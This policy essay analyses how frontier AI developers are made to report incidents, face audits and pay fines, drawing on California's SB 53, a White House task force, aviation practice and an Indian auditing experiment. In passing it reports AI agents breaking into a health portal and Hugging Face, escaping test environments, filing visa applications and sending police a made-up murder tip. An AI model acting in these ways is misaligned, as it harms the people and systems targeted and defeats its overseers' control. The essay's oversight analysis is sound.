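SB 53 would not have required anyone to send Australia a report on the Medicare case, even if the incident had qualified. Developers report to California's Office of Emergency Services. The office or the attorney general may then pass the report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The law does not mention foreign governments or victims. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect many governments to want incident reports when a model causes serious harm within their borders, and an incident involving a portal that holds health insurance records is an obvious example.

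The developer should first tell the organisation whose systems the model entered, because that organisation can change passwords and check what is missing. The developer need not wait for the authorities, and could send the victim a short warning and the state a fuller account on the same day. If the victim is a foreign government, the developer could tell it directly, and the developer's own government could follow up.

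Sending official reports to one central office has clear advantages. Staff who see reports from every developer can notice when several companies have had trouble with the same software, and a developer in an emergency does not have to look up 50 sets of instructions. An emergency office is used to acting quickly, but it needs people who understand AI agents. California's office appears to be hiring some, and Michael Chen, one of Singer's co-authors, has joined it.

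Members of the public can also report incidents to the California office. This is useful because a victim may notice a break-in before the developer does, as Hugging Face did. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. It should also have to review any report from an organisation that can show its own evidence of an attack. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues note that California still has to decide how to sort incident information, and it should give such reports high priority.

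Very little of this information will reach the public. SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the office must produce a yearly summary for the legislature and the governor. The summary must anonymise and combine the incidents, and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

Keeping incident reports confidential makes sense in the first days. If a flaw were made public before it was repaired, criminals would know where to attack, and a company that expects publicity will have its lawyers remove anything informative. But if reports stay secret permanently, other developers can't fix the same problem and voters can't tell whether officials acted on a warning. An annual total, such as "four incidents involving loss of control", is a poor substitute for the reports because it would not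 help an engineer repair anything.

Anonymity is also hard to achieve with so few companies. If the summary described a cyberattack by 700 agents on a website for sharing AI models, readers would know whose agents they were. The state should therefore publish a fuller account of each serious incident, including the company's name, once the developer and the victim have fixed the flaws. A 90-day limit, which security researchers often use when they disclose software flaws, would prevent slow fixes from delaying publication indefinitely. Officials could extend the limit if a flaw was still dangerous.

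### The White House demands immediate reports

On 8 October 2026 Anthropic told the US State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 19 visa applications through a public form on the department's website in August, and one more in May. An official quoted in Aydogan (2026), *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, said that the department processed none of the applications and that the model had not compromised any of the department's systems. Anthropic published a report the next day that confirmed several incidents but did not name the systems affected.

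Another incident was potentially more harmful. *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*, from Turkey's state broadcaster TRT Haber, says that an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a tip about a murder it had made up. More than two months passed before Anthropic told the police. TRT Haber calls this concealment, which would be fair only if Anthropic had known about the tip for much of that time. Either way, detectives could have wasted days on the tip or questioned an innocent person.

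Within days of the visa disclosure, the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force Trump had announced on 4 October, told AI companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their models. Its leaders warned that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls the demand a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI developers.

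The demand covers more than California's SB 53, since the visa applications and the false tip probably wouldn't count as critical safety incidents under that law. But it has much less legal force. Although the task force called reporting a national security obligation, its statement included no means of enforcement and no penalty for failing to report. Congress has not passed a law requiring such reports, and a president generally needs legal authority to impose a duty on private companies.

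MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, pointed to existing laws on product liability and corporate responsibility. Those laws may make a company pay for the harm it causes, but they do not obviously require it to tell the White House by any set deadline that its model has filled in a government form.

Companies may comply anyway, because they want government contracts and fear stricter rules. But "immediately" is a vague deadline and rogue behaviour is not defined, so even a company that wants to obey can't be sure what to report or how soon. An official could call almost any report late, or excuse a delay of months, depending on whether they like the company.

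The administration has done little since then to turn the demand into a rule. At its first official meeting on 15 October, the task force discussed no new laws or rules, but adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027. Stan reports that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and another vice chair, is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and other problems.

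On 3 December, administration officials met the companies that had signed the White House accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates they agreed for hiring auditors, introducing internal controls and convening board committees, but no deadline for reporting incidents. Michael's system could still become useful, since the federal government is better placed than California's to warn foreign governments and intelligence agencies. But for now, no known federal rule requires companies to report incidents to the White House.

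### How many incidents stay hidden?

California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 loss-of-control incidents to investigators but had made only 27 public, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

The allegation is about what OpenAI told the public. SB 53 does not require developers to publish incidents, so the allegation doesn't show that OpenAI broke the reporting deadline. The total also depends on what investigators counted as an incident, since the work of 700 agents over a weekend could be one incident or dozens. But the state obtained the figure through an investigation that included a subpoena, and a good reporting system would have given officials most of this information without one.

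Counting reports is also a bad way to compare companies. Suppose company A runs ten million agent tasks in a year and reports 40 incidents, while company B runs 100,000 and reports two. A looks 20 times worse, but it reported four incidents per million tasks and B reported 20. B may also have missed several because it has fewer people watching, so a company that monitors more carefully may look worse. Companies should therefore report how many tasks their agents ran and how much of that activity they monitored.

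A company's decision to report an incident also depends on how much reporting would cost compared with staying quiet. Suppose a report would cost the company $10 million in fines and lost business, and an unreported incident has a 20% chance of being exposed by someone else. If exposure brings the same $10 million loss plus a penalty for hiding the incident, staying quiet costs 0.2 × ($10 million + penalty) on average. The penalty would have to exceed $40 million for reporting to be cheaper.

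SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, according to McGuireWoods' *California’s First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements*. At that maximum, hiding the incident would cost the company $2.2 million on average, far less than reporting it. A larger penalty, cheaper reporting and better detection would all help. If the state reduced the cost of an honest report to $5 million, a penalty of just over $15 million would be enough to make reporting the better choice. If outsiders exposed half of all hidden incidents, even a small penalty would be enough.

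### What aviation does differently

American aviation has worked on incident reporting for half a century. In December 1974, a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain near Washington, D.C., killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding about when to descend. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn pilots at other airlines.

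The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports in 1976. Its staff remove identifying details, look for hazards and send out warnings.

Pilots who report an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, though the FAA may still formally find that they broke a rule. The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, and pilots can't use it if the FAA has found that they committed another violation in the previous five years. After an accident, the aircraft's operator must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates and publishes its findings.

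Aviation can therefore put learning first for some events and accountability first for others. A pilot who flew at the wrong altitude can report it in confidence, while a crash leads to a public investigation of the airline. AI law could make a similar distinction. A developer that finds a hole in its test environment before any agent uses it should get strong protection if it reports promptly. If an agent steals health records, its developer should expect investigators to publish what happened, and the people affected should keep their right to sue.

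The comparison has limits. Most of NASA's reports come from individual pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics, who are hard to identify among many thousands once their names are removed. A frontier developer is a large company, and competitors would recognise many of its incidents from the technical details even without its name. Its lawyers could also use a promise of leniency to protect it from the consequences of a policy its executives chose deliberately.

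The FAA's arrangement for airlines is a closer model. An airline can usually avoid a fine for an accidental violation if it tells the FAA promptly and before the agency finds out, stops the violation at once, and agrees to a lasting fix. A similar rule for AI would have given OpenAI a reason to report the first time its agents reached the internet in May 2026. The rule should not protect a developer that has a second incident through the same gap, files a false report, or reports only after the victim has gone public.

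Individual employees need protection too. An engineer who ignored an alarm by mistake is more likely to admit it if the company can't fire him for the admission, and his account may be the only way to find out why the alarm was confusing. Whistleblower laws protect people who accuse their employer, so employees who report their own mistakes need a separate protection.

California already partly separates the two jobs, since the Office of Emergency Services collects the reports and the attorney general brings the cases. But the law lets the office pass reports to other state agencies, so a company can't be sure that an honest report won't be used against it. A rule that prompt, truthful reports of near misses can't be the basis for a penalty would make the separation effective, and the attorney general could still use evidence from other sources.

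Someone also has to study the reports. Under the November proposal, the Office of Emergency Services would investigate after each emergency shutdown, identify the lessons and update its safety guidance, according to UA.News. That is a good procedure, but it would apply only to incidents severe enough for the state to order a model to stop. The office should do the same after any serious break-in and send the technical findings to every frontier developer within weeks. OpenAI's rivals also run agents on shared internal services, and they need to know what went wrong to check those services for similar flaws.

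## Who should check that developers do what they say?

Frontier developers should have to let an outside body examine their records, staff and models, and a public authority should choose that body. Developers now usually choose their own checkers and often pay them. In an experiment in India, auditors reported factories' pollution far more honestly when the factories could no longer choose or pay them. AI safety is harder to measure than pollution, so the same reform would probably achieve less in AI, but it would still help. Even a good auditor will miss things that employees know, so the law also needs to protect employees who report a danger.

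### Testing a model and auditing a company

An audit examines whether a company does what it has promised and what the law requires. A company can accurately test what its model can do and still fail an audit because a manager ignored the result. In the virus example, an auditor would check whether the company ran the test it had described, whether the extra safeguards were working on the day of release, and whether hundreds of employees had already been using the model for a month.

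In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors both to verify what a company claims and to judge its systems and practices against outside standards. They want audits to cover the whole company, because an unreleased model can still cause harm and good test results reveal little about who can copy a model's weights. Their list of risks is wider than California's and includes misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Several of the contributors work for groups that evaluate models, including METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit if more companies needed audits. But the proposal has precedents in finance and food safety, where outside audits are routine.

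An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required independent audits starting in 2030. Legislators dropped the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

### An audit from start to finish

Suppose the developer in the virus example released its model in June and an audit begins in September. The auditor and the company first agree on the scope. A narrow audit might cover only the biology test and the release decision. A wider one would also cover the weeks when employees used the model internally, the security of the weights, and the managers who approved the release. The company shouldn't be able to stop the auditor from widening the scope later, because an auditor who finds something odd in the security logs must be free to investigate it.

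The auditor also needs a standard to judge the company against. This could be the company's own framework, the law, a published industry standard or a mixture. If the standard is only the framework, and the framework sets a threshold of 90, the auditor can't object to that threshold.

Auditors also need access to the evidence. Brundage and colleagues list the inner workings of models, training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. For the virus test, the auditor would want the original answers as well as the summary, a version of the model without its filters, and the emails in which managers discussed the score. Some of this is extremely sensitive, so the company could show the most secret items to only a few members of the audit team, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

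Auditors can't read every record, so they take samples. Suppose the company has logged several thousand instances of access to the weights, and 5% of them lacked the required approval. If the auditor picks 60 at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. The auditor has to draw the random sample, because a company that selected the 60 entries itself could easily pass by choosing only approved ones.

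The auditor then writes up the findings and lets the company correct factual errors. A useful finding is specific, such as "400 employees used the model for nine days before the company ran the biology test, although its framework required the test first." If the company shows that the number was 40, the auditor should correct it, but the company should not be able to replace the finding with a vague statement such as "some opportunities for improvement exist in pre-deployment processes".

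Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version. The regulator should always get the full report, as it would under California's November plan. If only the company has it, executives can ignore a bad finding as long as nobody asks about it.

An audit also goes out of date. If the company adds a tool in October that lets the model order laboratory supplies, the September conclusion may no longer hold. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each report to state the conditions under which it remains valid, and to lapse when those conditions change. A yearly audit could examine things that change slowly, such as management, with extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident.

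### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion about a company's security with very different degrees of certainty if one read the company's description of it and the other spent three months trying to break in. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how certain an audit's conclusions are.

| Level | How far the auditor relies on the company | What the auditor can conclude | Is it possible now? |
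|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Heavily | A particular system has certain properties, assuming the company's information is accurate | Yes, this is the best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | Less, because the auditor sees more non-public information | How well the company as a whole handles its risks, though some trust is still necessary | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Less again, because the auditor verifies more claims directly | Firmer conclusions about the whole company, without ruling out every serious deception | Not yet |
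| AAL-4 | As little as possible | The company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI. At that level, an auditor might correctly report that a model's filters blocked 99% of dangerous questions without knowing that the company planned to switch off the filters for large customers. An AAL-2 auditor would have a better chance of finding the plan in the company's records. Only an AAL-4 auditor could be confident that the company had not hidden such a plan.

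METR's review of the attack on Hugging Face had similar limits. Because its team had only a short visit and incomplete records, it could describe what the agents did in July but could not rule out an earlier escape. The findings were still useful, but customers or politicians might hear that "independent experts examined the company" and assume the experts could see everything.

A law that requires an audit should therefore specify the level. Otherwise companies will tend to buy the cheapest audit that satisfies the law. AAL-2 would be a sensible minimum for the largest developers once enough auditors have learned to do it. Requiring AAL-4 now would be pointless, because nobody knows how to carry it out.

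### Who could do the checking?

The candidates have different weaknesses, as the table shows.

| Checker | Access | Skill | Independence | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | In the United States, only what developers agree to | Can use classified information, but can't match company salaries | No need to please developers, but exposed to political pressure | $10 million a year in the United States |
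| Private auditor hired by the developer | Whatever the contract allows | Varies from firm to firm | Weak, since the developer can hire someone else next year | Can grow as demand grows |
| State-approved verification organisation | Depends on the law; California's present scheme is voluntary | The state can set a minimum | Depends on who selects and pays it | California's scheme starts in January 2027 |
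| Embedded evaluator | Potentially the best, because the evaluator sees daily work | High at groups such as METR | At risk from friendships and from dependence on the host | Needs a permanent team at each company |

A government institute seems the obvious choice. Brundage and colleagues report that the British and American institutes found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. But the American institute, now the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is in poor shape. According to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), its budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, it has no permanent leader, and it has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that White House officials had recently asked the centre to report informally to them. Critics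 fear that the White House could soften the centre's findings to suit the industry, while others think the connection could bring the centre more money and influence.

Hatheway (2026) points out in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that the centre also depends on voluntary agreements with developers. She adds that most of the researchers who could evaluate a frontier model work for the companies that build them. As an example of the pay gap, Hashim notes in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the typical salary of an American professor in economics, philosophy or political science. More money would help the government's evaluators, but they would still need a legal right of access and protection from political interference.

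Private auditors can expand faster. An audit requirement creates demand, which gives firms a reason to hire and train people. Illinois will rely on private auditors when its yearly audits begin in 2028, and Google called in June 2026 for audits of frontier models under government oversight. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that organisations assessed only because the law demands it tend to do the minimum, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California Assembly, worries more about voluntary tests that a company runs for show. Her concern seems more serious, because a legal minimum still requires companies to do something, and the state can raise it.

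California has started to build a system of approved checkers. Senate Bill 813, which Newsom signed in September 2026, provides for independent verification organisations that assess AI systems and models. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets requirements for the organisations' expertise, but the framework is voluntary, according to Senator Jerry McNerney's office. A companion law, Assembly Bill 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Together the laws should make it easier to tell competent auditors from unqualified ones, but they don't require OpenAI or Anthropic to hire an auditor.

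An earlier draft of SB 813 would have gone further by setting up a state commission to publish minimum standards and more demanding ones for AI auditors to apply, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. CalMatters reports that the November plan would bring back state standards, make verification compulsory and let the state revoke the licence of an organisation that lost its independence or lacked technical skill.

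Embedded evaluators are there when something happens. A yearly auditor would have learned about OpenAI's alarm of 27 June 2026 months later, if at all. An evaluator working alongside the security team could have asked that afternoon why agents were leaving messages for one another. In his September order, Newsom asked whether California should require companies to host a verification organisation on site, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, says in Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026) that the November report recommends making embedded evaluators mandatory.

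But evaluators who work alongside the same engineers every day may start to see problems their way. They also depend on the company's goodwill, since it can delay answering their questions. Rotating the staff every year or two would reduce the first problem, and a legal right to documents and interviews would reduce the second. It would also help to have a different organisation carry out the yearly audit, so that someone without those relationships reads the evaluators' notes.

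Another idea considered in September was to have independent third parties write the companies' safety plans. That might produce better plans, but the organisation that wrote a plan should not also audit it, because it would be reluctant to report that a threshold it had set was too high.

All these arrangements need the same few people. METR sent six employees to Anthropic. Teams of that size at eight developers would require 48 evaluators, not counting the people needed to carry out yearly audits or check the evaluators' work. O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues say a full assessment requires experts in fields as different as cybersecurity, privacy and mental health, as well as people who can examine a company's internal incentives. No single group has all of these, so auditors will often have to form teams from several organisations. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also conclude that California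 needs to strengthen its supply of evaluators. A new law should probably begin with the few largest developers and the most dangerous capabilities, because otherwise hurried or unqualified auditors will do some of the work.

### When the company picks and pays its auditor

Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs so that the labs will keep working with them. Bauer-Kahan has heard the same from evaluators, one of whom told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

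This pressure can distort a report even if nobody lies. An evaluator that expects to return next year may drop a doubtful finding or describe a serious weakness as an area for further work. Evaluators that charge nothing face the same pressure, because they need access to new models to do their job. Any organisation willing to tell a California hearing about the pressure is probably better at resisting it than one that says nothing.

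Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, bond sellers could effectively shop among credit rating agencies for the rating they wanted. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, fears that the same will happen with AI audits, Jefferson Public Radio reports. She wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common pool, an idea that Anthropic has endorsed. In September 2026, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking companies to use evaluators who control what they publish and disclose conflicts of interest. The letter also suggested giving several groups access at once, on the same terms as the company's own safety staff. This would make it harder for a developer to punish one critical group by favouring another.

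Disclosure alone is a weak remedy for an auditor's conflict of interest. If a report states that the developer paid the auditor two million dollars, readers know to be sceptical, but they still don't know which findings, if any, the auditor left out.

### What happened when auditors in Gujarat stopped working for the polluters

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a stronger remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, highly polluting factories there had to hire a certified auditor to measure their emissions three times a year. Regulators, auditors and factories all agreed that the reports were unreliable, even though an audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row and the regulator could revoke a firm's certificate for false reports. An audit often cost less than taking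 the measurements would have, so some auditors had presumably made up the numbers.

The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half of them, chosen at random, carried on as before. For the others, the researchers and the state regulator changed four things:

- they assigned an auditor to each factory at random;
- they paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees, when the usual price was about 24,000;
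- they sent independent engineers to repeat a random 20% of the readings, without warning;
- in the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings matched the engineers'.

Toward the end of the experiment, engineers also made surprise visits to factories under the old system. There, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that the factory was within the legal limit. Many of these readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Under the new system, such false readings were 23 percentage points less common, a fall of about 80%.

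Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore came from the incentives, not from better auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the group with the new system, and the dirtiest factories had improved most. Gujarat's regulator reserved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, so those factories faced the greatest risk from an honest report. Accurate audits would probably have reduced pollution much less if the regulator had never punished anyone.

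Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They have some non-experimental evidence that the bonus for accuracy helped. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. Without the repeat visits, for example, a factory could have bribed its assigned auditor despite the higher fee.

### Would the same reform work for AI?

The Gujarat experiment is the best available evidence for letting the state assign auditors, which California's November report told legislators to consider. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI says the report deliberately leaves the legislature to decide who selects and pays the verification organisations. That decision may matter more than most of the technical standards, because certification and compulsory rotation failed to keep Gujarat's auditors honest while factories chose and paid them.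 Both measures resemble ones California already has or could easily add.

However, pollution has an agreed measure. An engineer who doubts an auditor's reading can use the same instrument in the same chimney a week later and expect a similar number. By contrast, two competent teams can test the same AI model for dangerous biology skills and get very different scores because one wrote better prompts. If the second team scores higher, the first may have been dishonest, careless or unlucky. A bonus for matching the second team's score could encourage auditors to use the most conventional methods to get the same answer as everyone else.

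Much of what an AI auditor checks is factual, like a pollution reading from a chimney. A second auditor can check again whether the company ran its biology test before the release, how many employees had access to the weights on 1 June, or how long staff took to respond to an alarm. Repeat checks would work well for these facts. For harder judgements, the regulator could ask two teams to work separately and then explain any disagreement, without assuming that either was lying.

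Another difference is that auditors in Gujarat took many readings, while an auditor of AI companies would write only a few reports a year. If each reading or report has a 20% chance of a repeat visit, an auditor who falsifies ten readings has an 89% chance of at least one visit, but an auditor who falsifies two reports would have only a 36% chance. Because there are so few AI companies to audit, California could afford to repeat part of every audit.

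Even an assigned auditor may hope to get a job at the company or sell it other services. Brundage and colleagues therefore want waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, in either direction, and a body that audits the auditors. They take the idea from American accounting, where a 2002 law created a nonprofit board to supervise the auditors of public companies.

California should also make sure that the way it raises money doesn't discourage thorough audits. According to CalMatters, the November report suggests funding a public computing project with a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors. If the surcharge is a percentage of those fees, companies will pay a larger surcharge for a thorough audit than for a superficial one. A fixed annual levy on every large developer would avoid this, and the state could use it to pay the auditors at a set rate.

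### A market in regulators

Gillian Hadfield, one of the four experts who advised on the November report, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a more ambitious role for private bodies in a system they call regulatory markets. The government would choose an outcome, such as a very low risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon, and license private regulators to achieve it by whatever methods they think best. Every developer would have to hire one of these regulators, which would compete for customers. The government would supervise the regulators and could withdraw their licences.

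Under this arrangement, the government still makes the political choice about risk, while people who can change their methods quickly do the technical work. Competing regulators should also have more reason than a government agency with a monopoly to look for cheaper or more accurate tests.

The main fear is that regulators will compete by being lenient. Suppose a strict regulator takes 30 days to approve a model, a lenient one takes five, and each day of delay costs the developer two million dollars. Choosing the lenient regulator saves the developer 50 million dollars, which far outweighs any difference in fees if both charge about five million. The strict regulator will lose its customers or become less strict.

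Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to catch private regulators that are too lenient by checking their results, which works if failures are frequent. A city can find out within months that a private water inspector is missing dirty water. But catastrophes are much rarer. If the government wants the yearly risk of a catastrophe below 1 in 1,000 and a lenient regulator allows 1 in 100, there is still a 95% chance that none will happen in five years. The lenient regulator would then look as good as a strict one and cost less.

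The government would therefore need to measure something that happens more often. It could count models' attempts to escape test environments, stage surprise drills or have its own experts repeat some of the regulators' tests. It could also assign regulators to developers, as in Gujarat, and give more work to regulators whose findings prove accurate. Developers could then no longer reward leniency, but regulators would still have a reason to do better. Regulators would compete less on price, but that matters little when delay hurts developers more than fees do.

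California's plan and the FRONTIER Act borrow from this model, since licensed private bodies would judge companies against publicly set goals. Whether those bodies end up competing to be the most lenient will depend heavily on who chooses the body that judges each company. Peer inspection in the nuclear industry avoided this problem partly because operators could not choose a different inspector.

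### What only employees know

An auditor has to know what to ask for. If a manager phones the biology team and tells them to stop testing once the score reaches 39, there may be no record of the instruction. The auditor will see a score below 40, but someone on the team would know how it came about. OpenAI's timeline suggests that employees had seen signs of trouble weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

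California's SB 53 gives some of these employees legal protection. According to Morrison Foerster (2025), a developer may not prevent or punish a disclosure by a "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. A developer that breaks its own framework violates the law, so the employee in the phone example might not have to prove that a disaster was close. Large developers must also give anyone who uses their anonymous reporting channel a monthly update on what they have done about the report. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits the law with making companies inform employees of their rights.

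The protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A biosecurity researcher qualifies, but an accountant who notices that the company has cancelled its security contract probably doesn't. California's general whistleblower law may still protect her if she reports a suspected breach of the law. Contractors and former employees aren't covered either. Leaving out contractors was a choice, since the July 2025 draft had covered them, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025).

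Protecting contractors and former employees too, as the November report recommends, would help. Contractors do much of the testing at AI companies, and a company can end a contract without explaining why. Former employees can often speak more freely because they no longer fear being fired, but they may still be sued over a confidentiality agreement. The new law should also drop the job-based test, because the person who sees a problem is often not the one responsible for it.

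SB 53 also protects employees only when they report to the attorney general, federal authorities, their managers, or other covered employees with the power to investigate or fix the problem. Leaving out outside evaluators looks like a serious omission now that METR and others work inside the labs. A clear rule on what employees may tell an evaluator would also have helped both sides in the dispute over OpenAI's October dismissals.

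Protection for employees who talk to an approved evaluator should be fairly easy to add. The evaluator is already bound to keep trade secrets, so the company risks much less than if the employee went to a newspaper. Evaluators may need protection too. An embedded evaluator usually works for an outside organisation, so a law that covers only a developer's employees would not protect one who reported a danger to the attorney general. Extending the law to contractors might protect evaluators if legislators define "contractor" broadly enough to include people whom the developer neither employs nor pays.

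## What can a regulator do to a developer that does not comply?

An auditor or employee who discovers a violation can only report it, so a safety law's effectiveness also depends on what the regulator can do next. The European Commission, which has the strongest powers, can demand documents, fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and take a model off the European market. California and New York can demand documents too, but the fines in their AI safety laws are tiny compared with what a large company can gain by releasing a major model a few weeks early. Neither state's law lets officials shut off a dangerous model immediately. The states should have that power, with quick review by a judge, and their fines should rise with a company's revenue.

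### From a letter to a shutdown

The table lists a regulator's possible powers from mildest to most severe.

| Power | What it means for the developer | Who has it in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | It must hand over documents or answer questions | European Commission; state attorneys general |
| Public finding | Customers and investors learn what it did wrong | Attorneys general, for example when they file a complaint in court |
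| Fine | It pays for a past violation | California, New York and the EU, among others |
| Court order | A judge tells it to do something or stop doing it | State courts, mostly under general law |
| Market restriction | It must limit sales of a model or withdraw it | European Commission |
| Emergency shutdown | It must switch off a model immediately | No state; California's November plan would create this power |
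| Refusal or loss of a licence | It may not develop or release the model at all | Nobody; some bills would create a licence |

An information request places little burden on a company, but a regulator can rarely justify anything more severe until it has the facts. State attorneys general can subpoena documents and compel testimony before they sue, according to Mondaq's *Where AI Regulation Stands Today Part 2*. But a company can answer slowly or say very little. California alleges in its complaint against OpenAI that the company answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, which cites CyberScoop. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office, and no court has tested the allegation.

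Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, when the European Commission requests information from a developer, it must state the purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission's AI Office can run its own evaluation of the model.

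Publishing findings also costs a regulator little, and it can help companies that did nothing wrong. If a regulator explains how it interprets a vague promise in one company's framework, other developers can correct similar wording in their own. But a finding hurts a company only if its customers care about the finding. A business that uses a model to write software may keep using it even if the developer skipped a biology test.

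### Why a severe power makes a mild one work

The best-known theory of how such powers fit together is the enforcement pyramid, which Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. At the base, the regulator persuades and warns, and most cases end there. If a company doesn't cooperate, the regulator moves up to fines, then to suspending its licence, and finally to revoking it. When the company starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

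The severe penalties at the top of the pyramid affect how companies respond to the mild measures at its base. Suppose answering a regulator's letter properly would cost a company $2 million in staff time. If the worst that can follow is a $1 million fine, the company saves money by ignoring the letter. If there is also a 10% chance that the regulator will suspend sales, and a suspension would cost $200 million, ignoring the letter costs at least $20 million on average. The company will answer, and the regulator will probably never have to suspend sales.

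A severe power works poorly alone, so a regulator also needs several milder measures, so that it can always threaten something it would be willing to do. No official is likely to switch off a product that millions of people use because its developer filed a document two weeks late. The company knows this, so the threat doesn't deter small violations.

Regulation of American nuclear power had roughly this structure. The industry's own inspectors could rely mostly on grades and embarrassment because a federal regulator could close a plant. California's SB 53 has only the lower part of the pyramid. Officials can ask a developer to comply, and the attorney general can sue for a modest fine, but the law gives them no stronger penalty.

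Escalating enforcement one step at a time works better for repeated, fairly small violations than for sudden disasters, because it lets the regulator learn whether a company is careless or merely made a mistake. But if a model is helping someone attack a power grid, there is no time for a warning letter. The law should therefore let officials start with some of the strongest measures in an emergency and require them to explain why they did.

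### What the fines are

Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large frontier developer can owe up to $1 million per violation, depending on how severe the violation is. The penalty applies if the company:

- fails to publish or send a document that SB 53 requires;
- makes a prohibited misleading statement;
- fails to report an incident as the law requires;
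- breaks its own safety framework.

Only the attorney general can bring the case. The section does not explain how to count violations. If a company releases a model without a promised test and leaves the model on the market for 30 days, the state might argue that the company committed 30 violations, while the company would argue that it committed one.

From 1 January 2027, New York will be able to fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation of its RAISE Act and up to $3 million for each later one. According to National Law Review, the state can also impose a penalty of $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing, for certain failures to file or for false information. Private citizens can't sue under the Act.

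The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Above €500 million in turnover, the 3% figure is higher, so the maximum fine grows with turnover. The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026.

### When does a fine deter?

As in the prisoner's dilemma, a fine deters a company that cares only about money if the expected penalty is larger than the gain from breaking the rule. To see how the three laws compare, assume that:

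- a developer earns $40 billion a year;
- a tenth of that, $4 billion, depends on a new model;
- following the law would delay the model's release by 20 days;
- the company would lose all the sales from those 20 days and save no costs.

The gain from breaking the law is then:

$4 billion × 20 ÷ 365 ≈ $219 million

| Maximum fine | Amount for this company | Chance of paying needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
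| California, one violation | $1 million | Cannot deter, even at 100% |
| New York, one later violation | $3 million | Cannot deter, even at 100% |
| EU, 3% of turnover | $1.2 billion | About 18% |

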